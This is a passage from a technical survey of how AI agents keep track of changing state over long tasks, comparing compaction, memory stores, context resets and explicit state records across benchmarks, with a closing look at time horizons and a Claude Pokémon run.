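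Anthropic's *Compaction* describes how Claude summarizes a conversation when it reaches a token threshold. The service stores the summary in a special block, and the agent continues from there. On later requests, the service drops everything before that block. If the summary omits the server's new port number, the agent has to get it from the server again.

A threshold triggers compaction regardless of what the agent is doing. Anthropic now recommends on-demand compaction where available, which lets the developer choose when to compact. AWS's *Compaction*, which covers Claude models on Amazon's cloud, dates the threshold method to January 2026 and lists a newer mechanism from September. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, compacts by default when the context reaches 90% of the window. If the agent has a memory tool, Inspect first warns it to save what it needs,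 according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

OpenAI's service replaces the old context with an encrypted item that people are not meant to read. Developers therefore can't check it for an outdated port number or a false belief the way they could check a summary in plain English.

Harnesses can also delete material by rule instead of summarizing it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how to clear old tool results, or the model's old reasoning, before the prompt reaches the model. This step can't introduce a false statement because no model rewrites the text. But a rule based on age deletes the output showing port 8081 just as it deletes a useless file listing.

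A memory store can be a plain file of notes, but a larger one needs a search system. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems turn conversations into separate facts or events. When the agent needs information, the system looks for entries that share words or meaning with the request, follows links between entries, or filters them by date. A search for "server port" may return entries for both 8080 and 8081, because both match.

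Finally, an agent can reset its own context. It saves its progress, calls a tool that clears the conversation, and starts again with only its instructions and notes. Unlike compaction, which summarizes the whole conversation when the context is cut, a reset keeps only what the agent has already written down.

*Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) explains when losing information must lead to errors. If two histories require different responses later on but leave the agent with the same retained record, the agent can't respond correctly to both. For example, a restart might move a server to port 8081 in one history and leave it on 8080 in the other. If both summaries record only that the restart succeeded, even a perfect agent can't know where to send its next request without checking.

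Storage of b bits can distinguish up to 2^b cases, so ten bits are enough to identify one port out of a thousand. A summary therefore rarely loses a fact like this for lack of space.

### Three methods against the full transcript

Luo and colleagues compared the full transcript with three ways of shortening or reorganizing it. ACON uses guidelines optimized by its developers to compress the history once it passes a threshold. PACE varies how much detail it keeps about each past step according to the step's predicted relevance to the next action. HiAgent organizes completed work by subgoal. All of them ran in the same simple loop with the same three models.

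These are the success rates on LOCA-bench, where agents handle tasks such as listing exams from a course website, and the accuracy on ClinDiag, where they gather evidence to diagnose patients:

| Benchmark and model | Full transcript (%) | ACON (%) | PACE (%) | HiAgent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCA-bench, Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6 | 49.9 | 17.3 | 24.6 |
| LOCA-bench, Kimi-K3 | 69.7 | 70.9 | 41.5 | 49.5 |
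| LOCA-bench, GLM-5.3 | 62.9 | 65.9 | 38.3 | 45.9 |
| ClinDiag, Qwen3.7-Plus | 38.9 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 40.1 |
| ClinDiag, Kimi-K3 | 49.2 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| ClinDiag, GLM-5.3 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 43.4 | 44.9 |

On LOCA-bench, ACON gained 1 to 6 points, while PACE lost 25 to 28 and HiAgent lost 17 to 20. The task may explain much of this. A LOCA-bench agent has to collect exact details from many places and use them together at the end, so a detail that looks irrelevant to the next action can be essential fifty steps later. ACON leaves the transcript unchanged until it grows long, which limits how much detail it can lose. Its success rate also fell more slowly than the full transcript's in the larger environments, where there was more redundant text to remove.

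The results on diagnosis were less consistent. None of the three methods beat the full transcript with GLM-5.3, and ACON lost more than 10 points with Kimi-K3. On the other two benchmarks, which involve simulated household tasks and faults in software systems, the methods matched or beat the transcript in 17 of 18 comparisons. In the remaining comparison, the method did worse by one case out of 103.

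Luo and colleagues developed a competing method, PoS, and ran the others themselves, so PACE and HiAgent might do better if their own developers ran them. But the same team also ran ACON, which improved results on LOCA-bench, so a general bias against rival methods is less likely to explain the losses. More plausibly, shortening the history helps when it removes repetition and hurts when the task depends on scattered details.

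### Agents that reset their own context

If the right time to shorten the record depends on the task, the agent may be well placed to choose it. In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave agents two extra tools for this. One maintains a list of completed subgoals, remaining subgoals and facts the agent has verified. The other clears the conversation and returns that list, so the agent starts afresh with its instructions, the question and the list.

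Without any training, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 60.2% to 65.0% accuracy on GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, and from 22.7% to 30.7% on 150 BrowseComp questions, which require long web searches. In one BrowseComp run, the agent without the tools settled on a wrong answer to an early part of the question and could not find its mistake among 42 search results. The agent with the tools had recorded each name after verifying it, and it recovered.

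Weaker models gained less. Qwen3-8B improved by one point on GAIA, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.9 points because it couldn't reliably write valid calls when it had four tools instead of two.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 20.4% to 42.8%, but much of the gain probably didn't come from better memory. The model was trained on thousands of runs, most of them by Claude Sonnet 4, so it learned to imitate a stronger model. CK-Pro-8B, a trained agent of similar size, scored 43.7% overall. On the hardest level, Zhu and colleagues' agent scored 19.8% and CK-Pro-8B scored 8.3%, but that level has only 12 questions.

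The trained agent also rarely used the reset. Qwen3-8B cleared its context 4.3 times per run before training and about once every five runs afterward, so resets can't account for most of the trained agent's success. Zhu and colleagues think the model learned to take better notes and so stopped searching for information it already had. The trained agent made 15 calls to the model per run, compared with 45 for the untrained agent without the tools, and processed about an eighth as much input.

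A reset removes the history an agent could use to repair an earlier mistake. If an agent lists a false statement among its verified facts and then clears its context, the new context contains the statement but none of the evidence against it.

### Summaries of summaries

In a long episode, each new summary may have to incorporate the previous one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied repeated rewriting in a related setting, where a model keeps written lessons from one task to the next. GPT-5.4 received correct solutions to 19 puzzles from the ARC-AGI family that it had already solved without help, wrote lessons from those solutions, and then tried the same puzzles again.

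When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19 puzzles after refreshing the lessons 50 times. When it revised the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round. The solutions were correct and identical in both conditions, so the loss was caused by the way the model revised its lessons.

The fall from 100% overstates the harm compared with having no memory, because the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model happened to solve. In ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, the model's average score still fell 20 points, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of revision.

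Newer models that could inspect, revise and delete their own notes also got worse after an initial gain. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, reached 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so it kept part of its gain. Some decline is expected, because the peak is the highest of several noisy scores.

Zhang and colleagues found that models grouped unrelated puzzles together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. An agent might similarly shorten "restart the server after changing its settings, but only on the test machine" to "restart the server after changing its settings". Models that could choose between keeping raw records and rewriting them mostly kept the records, and were about twice as accurate as models that had to rewrite. These lessons were for future tasks. A summary of the current task has to preserve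 particular facts more than general rules, but it can also lose a condition when it is summarized again.

### Cutting the record at event boundaries

ES-Mem, CompassMem, HiMem and CAST are memory systems that divide the record into events, in line with situation-model theory. A higher score for one of these systems wouldn't confirm the theory's prediction, because memory systems also differ in what they store and how they search it. A proper test would use one system and change only where it divides the record.

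The comparison of ACON and HiAgent is suggestive but far from such a test. HiAgent organizes the record around subgoals, and the end of a subgoal is an event boundary on the intention dimension. ACON instead compresses when the text gets too long. ACON did much better on LOCA-bench with all three models, but HiAgent did at least as well in eight of nine comparisons on the other three benchmarks. The two methods also condense text differently, so neither result can be attributed to where they cut it.

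Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction when they varied which experiences a model summarized together. Batches from a single kind of task produced better lessons than mixed batches, which fits the idea that a summary should cover one situation at a time. But they sorted separate tasks by type, while a harness has to decide where to cut a continuous run. The prediction is still plausible, but these comparisons don't test it.

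### When the stored facts reverse

A memory store that keeps every record intact can still mislead an agent once the world changes. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a series of 160 tasks in which a hidden rule determined which tool would work. The rule stayed the same for a while and then reversed. An agent with an append-only memory, which keeps every entry in use, did well at first. After the reversal it succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. The results were almost the same when the tasks involved real files.

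Replacing old entries with new ones did not help in this simulation, because the memory recorded only successes. The agent kept choosing the tool that used to work, so it kept failing and had no new success to record. The researchers' own system also counted failures. After a few failures, it moved the old entry to an archive, where ordinary searches would not find it. This system succeeded on 95.0% of tasks.

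Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for when a memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the probability that the store returns an outdated entry, η the probability that the agent follows it, and b the benefit of all the entries that are still correct. The memory is worse than none if

ξη > b

If the store returns an outdated entry in 60% of tasks and the agent follows it half the time, outdated entries alone make the agent fail in 30% of tasks. The store improves results overall only if its correct entries raise the success rate by more than 30 points.

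A fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions in these simulations, so the experiment shows how a memory can become harmful but not how often it would mislead a real agent. A capable model might try another tool after two failures.

Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to answer questions about facts that had changed. It was right 58.3% of the time with an append-only memory and 89.0% of the time when new facts replaced old ones. Their own system also scored 89.0%, so simple replacement is enough when the text states each new fact outright. But when a question required several linked facts, their system's score fell to 4%.

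*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that use tools. A search often returned old and new values together, with no dates or sources to show which was current. The agents then averaged the values, asked for clarification or picked the old one. The paper provisionally recommends overwriting facts that get revised, such as addresses, settings and schedules.

### What overwriting destroys

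Overwriting memory can also erase error messages that an agent still needs. *AMBER* (2026) compares an append-only memory for web agents with MemAgent, which rewrites its memory as it goes. When an agent tried an invalid action and received a clear error message, MemAgent's memory still contained the message two steps later in 25.6% of runs and five steps later in 0.8%. MemAgent then repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, versus 1.29 for the append-only agent.

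These findings are consistent with those of Zhou and colleagues because the memories hold different kinds of information. Later changes can't falsify a record of an event, such as "The site rejected this action", but a description of the present, such as "The server is on port 8081", can become false at any time. An agent needs to replace old descriptions of the present without deleting the history of what it tried. That history also mattered in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiments, where agents did worse when a rewritten transcript hid a mistake that remained in the world.

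An agent that rewrites its own notes can also fail to record an update correctly. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested whether agents use the current value of a fact after it changes. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that agents with a limited memory they maintained themselves scored 15 points lower than agents with the full conversation. Their accuracy fell from 68% to 28% as the conversations became 24 times longer. Replacing an old value works only if the agent notices the new one and finds the right entry to change.

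### Keeping the past out of view

One compromise is to store everything but show the agent only what still applies. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) tests a system in which a language model picks out the facts relevant to a question and hides those that newer facts have replaced. The hidden facts stay in the store, so the agent can still answer questions about the past. Of the several versions of the system compared, the one that never hid anything scored lowest.

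Agents may use outdated facts they can still see, even when those facts are labelled as old. *Ground Truth First* compares two ways of presenting a fact's history. Agents answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when the history was part of ordinary prose, but only 72 when they received a separate, dated entry for each version. The separate entries reintroduced outdated values, which the model sometimes used.

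Databases have long kept old versions of a record and marked them as replaced. *MoM* (2026) attributes the greater difficulty for agents to the lack of fixed fields. In a database, these fields show which values belong together, while an agent has to work this out from language. The model that updates the store can make mistakes, and the model that reads it has access to only part of it. An agent might file "the shop's port" and "the log-in address" as unrelated facts, then update one and leave the other unchanged.

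Even accurate memories can hurt an agent's performance. *REM* (2026) gave coding agents records of earlier runs and found that these helped agents of middling ability but lowered the scores of the strongest by several points. Each agent ran only once in each condition, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Strong agents can often work out what they need from the current code, in which case an old record adds little and may mislead them.

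Agents benefit most from records of things they can't look up again, such as a user's instruction, an exact detail from a page they have left, or a failed attempt. Records are most dangerous when they describe things that can change as if they were current, without giving a date or source.

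## Trials of explicit records of the current state

An explicit state record is a list of what is currently true, which an agent receives instead of the transcript or alongside it. The list must change whenever the world does. In the systems tested so far, a language model usually makes these updates, so the record can contain the model's mistakes.

### One restart in three kinds of record

In the earlier example, an agent has to install a new version of a shop's website and confirm that a customer can log in. Its log-in test uses port 8080, but the restart moves the site to port 8081.

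StateMem, which Fan and colleagues built alongside StateMemBench, stores short statements called units. After each turn, a language model reads the turn and the current units, adds new units, and marks any that the turn has replaced. It can also record that one unit depends on another. An ordinary program then follows these links and flags the units that depend on something that has just changed. After the restart, the record might look like this:

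| Unit | Status |
|---|---|
| The site is on port 8080 | Superseded |
| The site is on port 8081 | Active |
| The log-in test uses port 8080 | Needs a recheck, because the port changed |
| The agent must confirm that a customer can log in | Active |

When the model next answers a question, its prompt includes the active and flagged units but not the superseded one. The flag doesn't supply the right value, so the prompt also includes an instruction to recompute anything flagged from the current facts. If the model never linked the test to the port, the program has no link to follow, so the old number stays in the record unflagged.

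Luo and colleagues developed PoS (Progression of States). Its record contains entities (the server, the test), their states (the server is running) and the relations between them (the test connects to the server on port 8080). Each state and relation has a source and a level of confidence. The record also lists what the agent still has to learn, such as whether the new version accepts log-ins, and what it still has to do, such as correct the test. The agent works on one of these open items at a time and chooses its actions based on the record rather than the transcript.

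After each action, the agent drafts an update to the record. A separate call to the same model then checks the draft for internal contradictions and conflicts with the evidence. If the draft put the site on both port 8080 and port 8081, or on 8080 when the output showed 8081, the check should report the conflict, and the agent would revise the draft before using it.

PoS also tries to detect when the agent is stuck. It calculates a health score over the last eight updates:

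H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of items open at the start of that period that stayed open throughout. S is the share of updates that brought no progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the record returned to an earlier version. PoS calculates separate scores for things to learn and things to do, and uses the lower one. It treats the agent as stuck when H is 0.25 or less.

Suppose the agent keeps rerunning the log-in test on port 8080 and getting no reply. Its only open item stays open, so P is 1. If seven of the eight updates bring no progress, S is 0.875 and H is at most 0.125, so the agent counts as stuck. If four updates had brought progress and the record had not repeated itself, H would be 0.5 and the agent would continue. A high P alone does not trigger an intervention, because an item can stay open for a long time while the agent makes steady progress on it.

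When PoS detects a stall, it checks whether the record is static, repeating earlier states, or changing in ways that don't affect the open item. It then adds a matching instruction to the agent's prompt. Here, the instruction might forbid running the same test again and require a change relevant to the log-in.

Singh and colleagues designed Agent-BRACE to record how sure the agent is of each claim. One small model writes the record and labels each claim as confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. Another acts on the record. After a failed health check, for example, the first model could change "the server is up" from "almost certain" to "possible", which gives the second a reason to check again.

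The writer learns this through training. One of its rewards multiplies the share of new facts it recorded by the share of its claims that are up to date. For example, if the writer records one of the two new facts in the latest output, and one of its five claims is now false, the reward is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Other rewards depend on whether the claims match the true state of the environment, whether the writer uses the full range of labels, and whether the agent completes the task.

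### Which parts of StateMem help

Fan and colleagues tested StateMem on the 322 questions in StateMemBench. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 36.3% correctly with StateMem, 20.5% with the best alternative (a search for passages with a similar meaning), and 14.9% with the full transcript. Its answers matched the drift answer 49.1% of the time with StateMem and 64.0% with the transcript.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

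| Version of StateMem | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (% correct) | Qwen3.5-9B (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Units only | 17.4 | 15.5 |
| Units, with superseded ones marked | 29.8 | 17.1 |
| Complete system without the instruction to recompute | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Complete system without flags from dependency links | 37.3 | 22.2 |
| Complete system | 36.3 | 23.3 |

For DeepSeek, the largest gain came from marking superseded units. Splitting the conversation into units did little by itself.

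The dependency links did not help DeepSeek overall. It answered three more questions correctly without them, a difference too small to mean much. Even in the sequence scenarios, where an agent has to recalculate a total after one of its inputs changes, DeepSeek scored 37.5% without the links and 34.7% with them. In the long conversations, the links lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on control questions where the old value was still right. DeepSeek may have been able to recalculate dependent values without the links once it had a short list of current facts and an instruction to do so.

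The weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained little from StateMem. It scored 23.3%, about the same as the 22.4% for GraphRAG, a search system that builds a network of the people and things in a text. It also gave the drift answer about as often with StateMem (64.3%) as with the transcript (65.5%), so a record of the current value does not ensure that the model applies it.

StateMem also has an unfair advantage on this benchmark, because Fan and colleagues designed it to counter the same faulty strategies they used to generate the traps. They acknowledge this and treat the gain as an upper limit. As a fairer test, they point to two benchmarks that other researchers built, where StateMem did about as well as the transcript. With DeepSeek, it scored 65.6% on LongMemEval, compared with 66.6% for the transcript, and 59.2% on LoCoMo, compared with 58.7%.

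The LongMemEval average combines very different results for different types of question. StateMem scored 62.4% on questions about time, compared with 39.1% for the transcript, perhaps partly because it attaches a date to each unit. But on 56 questions about something the assistant had said, DeepSeek scored 100% with the transcript and 60.7% with StateMem. This result suggests that state tracking sometimes reduces recall, although Fan and colleagues conclude that it does not. A list of current facts omits much of what happened in a conversation, including details that a later question may be about.

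### Working out the state in a single call

StateMem calls a model after every turn, for a total of 165 to 600 calls per conversation. Fan and colleagues also tested a "wrapper", which keeps no record and uses far less computation. It is a set of instructions for the one call that answers the question. The model first traces, in up to 250 words, how each relevant value changed and what it is now. It then answers according to four rules: later statements replace earlier ones, standing rules outrank past examples, the model must recompute derived values, and a fact holds until something replaces it or it expires.

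Rereading the conversation and writing notes might help even without this structure, so in a control condition the model received the same material and word limit but only summarized the relevant information. The wrapper's instructions were only 155 tokens longer than the control's, and its output about 180 tokens longer. The researchers tested both with six memory and search systems and two models, using 60 questions from each benchmark.

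On StateMemBench, the wrapper beat the control by 15 to 32 points in all 12 combinations. For example, DeepSeek scored 28.3% with a memory system called Mem0, 56.7% with Mem0 and the control, and 71.7% with Mem0 and the wrapper. Much of that improvement came from rereading and taking notes, but the structure added another 15 points at almost no extra cost.

This comparison is the best evidence that a model benefits from stating what currently holds, because the wrapper and the control use nearly the same amount of text and number of calls. But the wrapper's four rules are also good advice for avoiding StateMemBench's traps, and the control gave no such advice. On LongMemEval, which Fan and colleagues did not design, the wrapper beat the control by 12 to 25 points with Qwen, but with DeepSeek the difference ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 5. Fan and colleagues suggest that a stronger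 model needs the structure less.

Qwen also scored higher with the wrapper than with StateMem itself, at least 56.7% compared with 28.3% on the same StateMemBench questions. When the model had to write a 250-word summary before it knew the question, it did worse than with no wrapper. A model that knows the question can look for the two or three values that matter, whereas one that maintains a record has to guess what a later question will require.

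Fan and colleagues reply that a lasting record is useful when the transcript no longer fits in the context. That is plausible, but StateMemBench doesn't test it, because its conversations contain at most about 15,000 tokens.

### PoS on four benchmarks

Luo and colleagues tested PoS on the same four benchmarks as ACON, PACE and HiAgent: LOCA-bench, ClinDiag, ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and RCA-100 (faults in software systems). These are the percentages of tasks the agents got right:

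| Benchmark and model | Full transcript | PoS | PoS without the consistency check | PoS without stall recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.7-Plus | 62.7 | 88.8 | 73.9 | 73.1 |
| ALFWorld, Kimi-K3 | 81.3 | 94.0 | 91.8 | 88.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-5.3 | 93.3 | 97.0 | 94.8 | 92.5 |
| LOCA-bench, Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6 | 56.4 | 44.6 | 48.2 |
| LOCA-bench, Kimi-K3 | 69.7 | 74.3 | 67.4 | 69.5 |
| LOCA-bench, GLM-5.3 | 62.9 | 70.9 | 62.7 | 65.7 |
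| RCA-100, Qwen3.7-Plus | 24.3 | 38.8 | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| RCA-100, Kimi-K3 | 36.9 | 51.5 | 48.5 | 46.6 |
| RCA-100, GLM-5.3 | 32.0 | 49.5 | 47.6 | 42.7 |
| ClinDiag, Qwen3.7-Plus | 38.9 | 45.0 | 44.5 | 42.4 |
| ClinDiag, Kimi-K3 | 49.2 | 54.8 | 54.5 | 50.8 |
| ClinDiag, GLM-5.3 | 46.9 | 52.2 | 51.5 | 48.5 |

PoS beat the transcript in all 12 cases, and it also beat every method of shortening or reorganizing the history that the researchers tried.

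The consistency check mattered most on LOCA-bench. Without it, PoS scored within about two points of the transcript with every model, so an unchecked record barely helped there. The check made little difference on ClinDiag, where the patient's condition doesn't change and stall recovery helped more.

In one RCA-100 case, an agent using Kimi-K3 could not tell whether an online shop's inventory service was slow because it was waiting for a database or because of processing inside the service. The agent kept searching logs that couldn't settle the question. PoS detected the stall and instructed the agent to look for evidence that would separate the two explanations. After three more unhelpful actions, the agent checked processor activity and later submitted the correct diagnosis. In tests with Qwen3.7-Plus, such tailored instructions worked better on all four benchmarks than a general prompt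 to recover.

PoS had less room to help where the transcript already worked well. On ALFWorld, it raised Qwen3.7-Plus's score by 26 points but GLM-5.3's by less than 4, from 125 to 130 of the 134 tasks. Strong models can still benefit, since GLM-5.3 gained the most on RCA-100, where all three models did badly with the transcript.

On LOCA-bench, the performance of PoS also declined less than that of the alternatives as the environment grew. Its success rate stayed broadly stable from 96,000 to 256,000 tokens, and at the largest size it completed 8 to 12 more of the 75 tasks than the best alternative, depending on the model. Its list of things still to learn may explain part of this, since many agents fail on LOCA-bench because they stop looking too soon. The result is weaker evidence of how well PoS handles facts that go out of date, because little in these environments changes unless the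 agent changes it.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate record can't make up for missing skill or knowledge. On LOCA-bench tasks that mainly require changing things in the environment, PoS succeeded only 36% to 41% of the time. In many of its wrong diagnoses on ClinDiag, the agent had received the right information but did not know enough medicine to interpret it.

The same model writes the record and checks it, so it may repeat its own mistake, as happened with the second copy of Gemini in the Pokémon run. Luo and colleagues reply that the check compares each update with the agent's observations, and that performance falls when they remove it. This shows that the check catches some errors, but it can't catch an error the model makes both when writing the record and when checking it against the same evidence.

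### What the upkeep costs

On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, the agent used an average of 356,000 tokens per case with the full transcript and 1.8 million with PoS, about five times as many. Choosing actions took a fifth fewer tokens with PoS because the agent read a compact record, but writing the record took 697,000 tokens and checking its consistency took 822,000. Removing the consistency check reduced PoS's total token use by 36% and its score by 7.8 points.

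Luo and colleagues gave every method the same number of actions but not the same number of tokens, so some of PoS's advantage may come from thinking longer about each action. A fairer comparison would give an agent that works from the transcript as many tokens as PoS, with the extra tokens used for several attempts or for checking its reasoning.

Limited evidence suggests that more reasoning is not enough. Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 50 LongMemEval questions with all the relevant conversations in the prompt. It answered 42 correctly without reasoning and 38 with it. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that reasoning solved the problem. Extra reasoning might be more useful to an agent that has to choose what to investigate than to a model answering questions.

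### Records that small models learn to write

Agent-BRACE shows that even small models can learn to keep a useful record. Singh and colleagues trained Agent-BRACE on one kind of text adventure, in episodes of up to 15 steps, then tested it on three kinds, in episodes of up to 100 steps. With Qwen3-4B, it won 79.3% of games on average, compared with 74.0% for the same model trained to act from its history. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, it won 72.8%, compared with 58.3%.

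The gain did not extend to every game. In a cooking game not used in training, Agent-BRACE with Qwen3-4B scored 69.0%, while the model trained to act from its history scored 75.5% and the untrained model scored 69.5%. When the researchers removed the two rewards for accurate tracking, the cooking score rose to 82.0%, but the scores on the other two games fell. The full set of rewards may have made the writer too specialized in the game it trained on.

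The finer scale of certainty seems to matter. When the writer could use only "confirmed" and "unknown", the average fell by 14 points with Qwen3-4B and 4.5 with Qwen2.5-3B. Replacing the writer with a model that wrote plain summaries lowered the average by about 34 points with either model, but this overstates the value of the labels because the summarizer did not learn during the games. Preventing the original writer from learning lowered it by about 22 points, so the form of the record might account for the other 11 or 12.

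The labels were only roughly accurate as probabilities. Singh and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to about 0.28 by step 14. The paper describes this as well below chance, but calling every claim 50% likely would have scored 0.25. The poor score is partly due to treating "unknown" as a probability of zero, when 54% of the claims with that label late in the games were true. The confident labels were much more reliable, with at least 95% of "confirmed" claims judged true. However, the model that judged them had also supplied rewards during training.

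A written belief can be a poor substitute for the full transcript when models haven't been trained to use one. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on five tasks, including guessing a secret word and diagnosing a customer's problem. After every step, the models rewrote their belief in plain prose and chose the next action from that belief alone. Compared with using the full transcript, performance fell by as much as 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

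The models sometimes reasoned badly, for example by assuming that a code could not contain the same digit twice, and sometimes wrote down events that had never happened. They corrected these errors when new feedback contradicted them, but by then they had wasted turns. On the tasks where performance fell sharply, models that wrote beliefs and also kept the transcript generally did better, which suggests that most of the harm came from losing the transcript.

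Lidayan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with a separate grade for each belief. In a code-guessing game, a belief earned the grade only if it listed exactly the digits still possible in each position. The trained model averaged 9.0 wrong guesses, compared with 9.7 for a model trained with the full transcript. A programming task had no such list, so the grade measured how well the model could reconstruct the user's last message from the belief. The resulting code passed 47.9% of its tests, compared with 45.5% without the grades and 51.9% with the transcript. None of these tasks ran for more than 20 steps, so they don't show whether errors would build up over hundreds.

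### Checking the world before changing the record

Checking only the transcript can't reveal anything the agent never observed. To address this, *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between three roles. A manager keeps the record and sets one subtask at a time but has no access to the environment. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context, and an auditor then inspects the files, programs or screen without changing them. The manager marks an item complete only if the auditor found evidence for it.

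In the restart example, the auditor could open the log-in test and see that it still used port 8080. The auditor might also have noticed that GPT-5's website was in the wrong folder, because the files would have been missing from the repository.

The harness raised the success rate of Qwen 3.7-Plus, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, whose tasks combine desktop programs with the command line. On command-line tasks alone, the rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. In one run without the harness, the agent struggled with an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps. With the harness, the record listed the evidence still missing, and later executors collected it.

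These gains can't all be attributed to the record, because the harness also splits up the task, gives the executor a fresh context each time, and sends unfinished work back for another attempt, for up to 25 rounds. When Luo and colleagues tested the harness on LOCA-bench, it scored 9 points higher than the transcript with Qwen3.7-Plus and 1.5 higher with GLM-5.3, but 2 points lower with Kimi-K3. It helped less consistently with diagnosis, where, they argue, an auditor has no finished product to inspect. Their rules also counted the auditor's inspections toward the limit on actions, which may have put the harness at a disadvantage.

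Auditing can raise or lower the number of tokens a model uses. On 17 game-related tasks, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.68 to 0.81 while cutting its token use from 16.5 million per task to 11.1 million. Qwen 3.7-Plus also improved, from 0.52 to 0.73, but its token use rose from 10.7 million per task to 34.3 million. Ma and colleagues think the stronger model needed fewer rounds of correction. A weaker model may therefore gain more from a record but use more tokens to maintain it.

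### The fifth prediction

Situation-model theory suggested that an explicit record of the current situation should help an agent, and the trials mostly support this. The broadest evidence comes from PoS, and the best-controlled comes from the StateMem wrapper. But the wrapper works out the state only when it is asked a question, whereas a reader maintains a situation model from one sentence to the next. For a capable model whose transcript still fits in the context, a record kept throughout the task may add little to what the model can work out when needed.

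The theory also implied that a false entry could make a record worse than none. The losses in ABBEL fit this, and so does the fact that PoS lost its advantage on LOCA-bench without the consistency check. Neither result tests the idea directly, because the researchers did not control which entries were false. An equivalent of Glenberg and Langston's experiment with pictures would give the same model an accurate record, a record with one planted error, or no record, and then compare its actions after the next change.

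## Comparisons of successive models

Strong models often gained less from an explicit record than weak ones did, so better models may eventually keep track of a long task without one. The clearest test would be to give successive models the same long task in the same harness, but in most public comparisons the harness, the task or the scoring changed along with the model.

### What longer time horizons show

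METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the horizon was about an hour of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

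This limits how often agents can lose track of the world on such tasks. If every hour's worth of human work carries the same risk of ruining the task, an agent with a one-hour horizon gets through each hour's worth 50% of the time, and an agent with a 27-hour horizon does so 97.5% of the time, because 0.5^(1/27) is about 0.975. The remaining 2.5% includes failures from every cause, so losing track of the world can't account for more than that.

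But the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better tracking. A model's horizon also grows if it has more knowledge, writes better code or detects its mistakes sooner. And the hours measure how long a task takes a person, not the length of the agent's episode. A task may take a person three days because it requires obscure knowledge, even though the situation changes very little during the work.

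The estimates are also rough. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. It has since added longer tasks, so the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from partly different sets of tasks.

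Models do worse when success is harder to define. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This looks more like a lack of judgement than a loss of coherence.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate differed more by type of work than between these two lengths. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

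Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's figures are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data. Agents may lose coherence in real work in ways that a self-contained test doesn't reveal, because colleagues change the code and the plans while the agent is working. But goals in real work are often vaguer too, and neither set of figures is broken down by cause of failure, so they can't be used to tell how much of the gap comes from lost coherence.

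### Claude and Gemini in Pokémon

A public stream of Claude playing Pokémon Red shows successive models in more detail. Claude Opus 4.5 reached Silph Co., an office building with many floors, after 29,000 steps and spent more than 50,000 steps there. It needed a key card lying on the ground, but it believed that such items were worthless and often mistook the card for an irrelevant character. It spent weeks rechecking the same floors. Later it spent 112,000 steps in a mansion where switches open and close barriers. It couldn't work out which switch did what, and it recorded its mistaken conclusions in its notes.

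Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game, in about 30,000 steps, while Opus 4.5 needed about 200,000. Each model was run only once, and two obstacles account for most of the difference.

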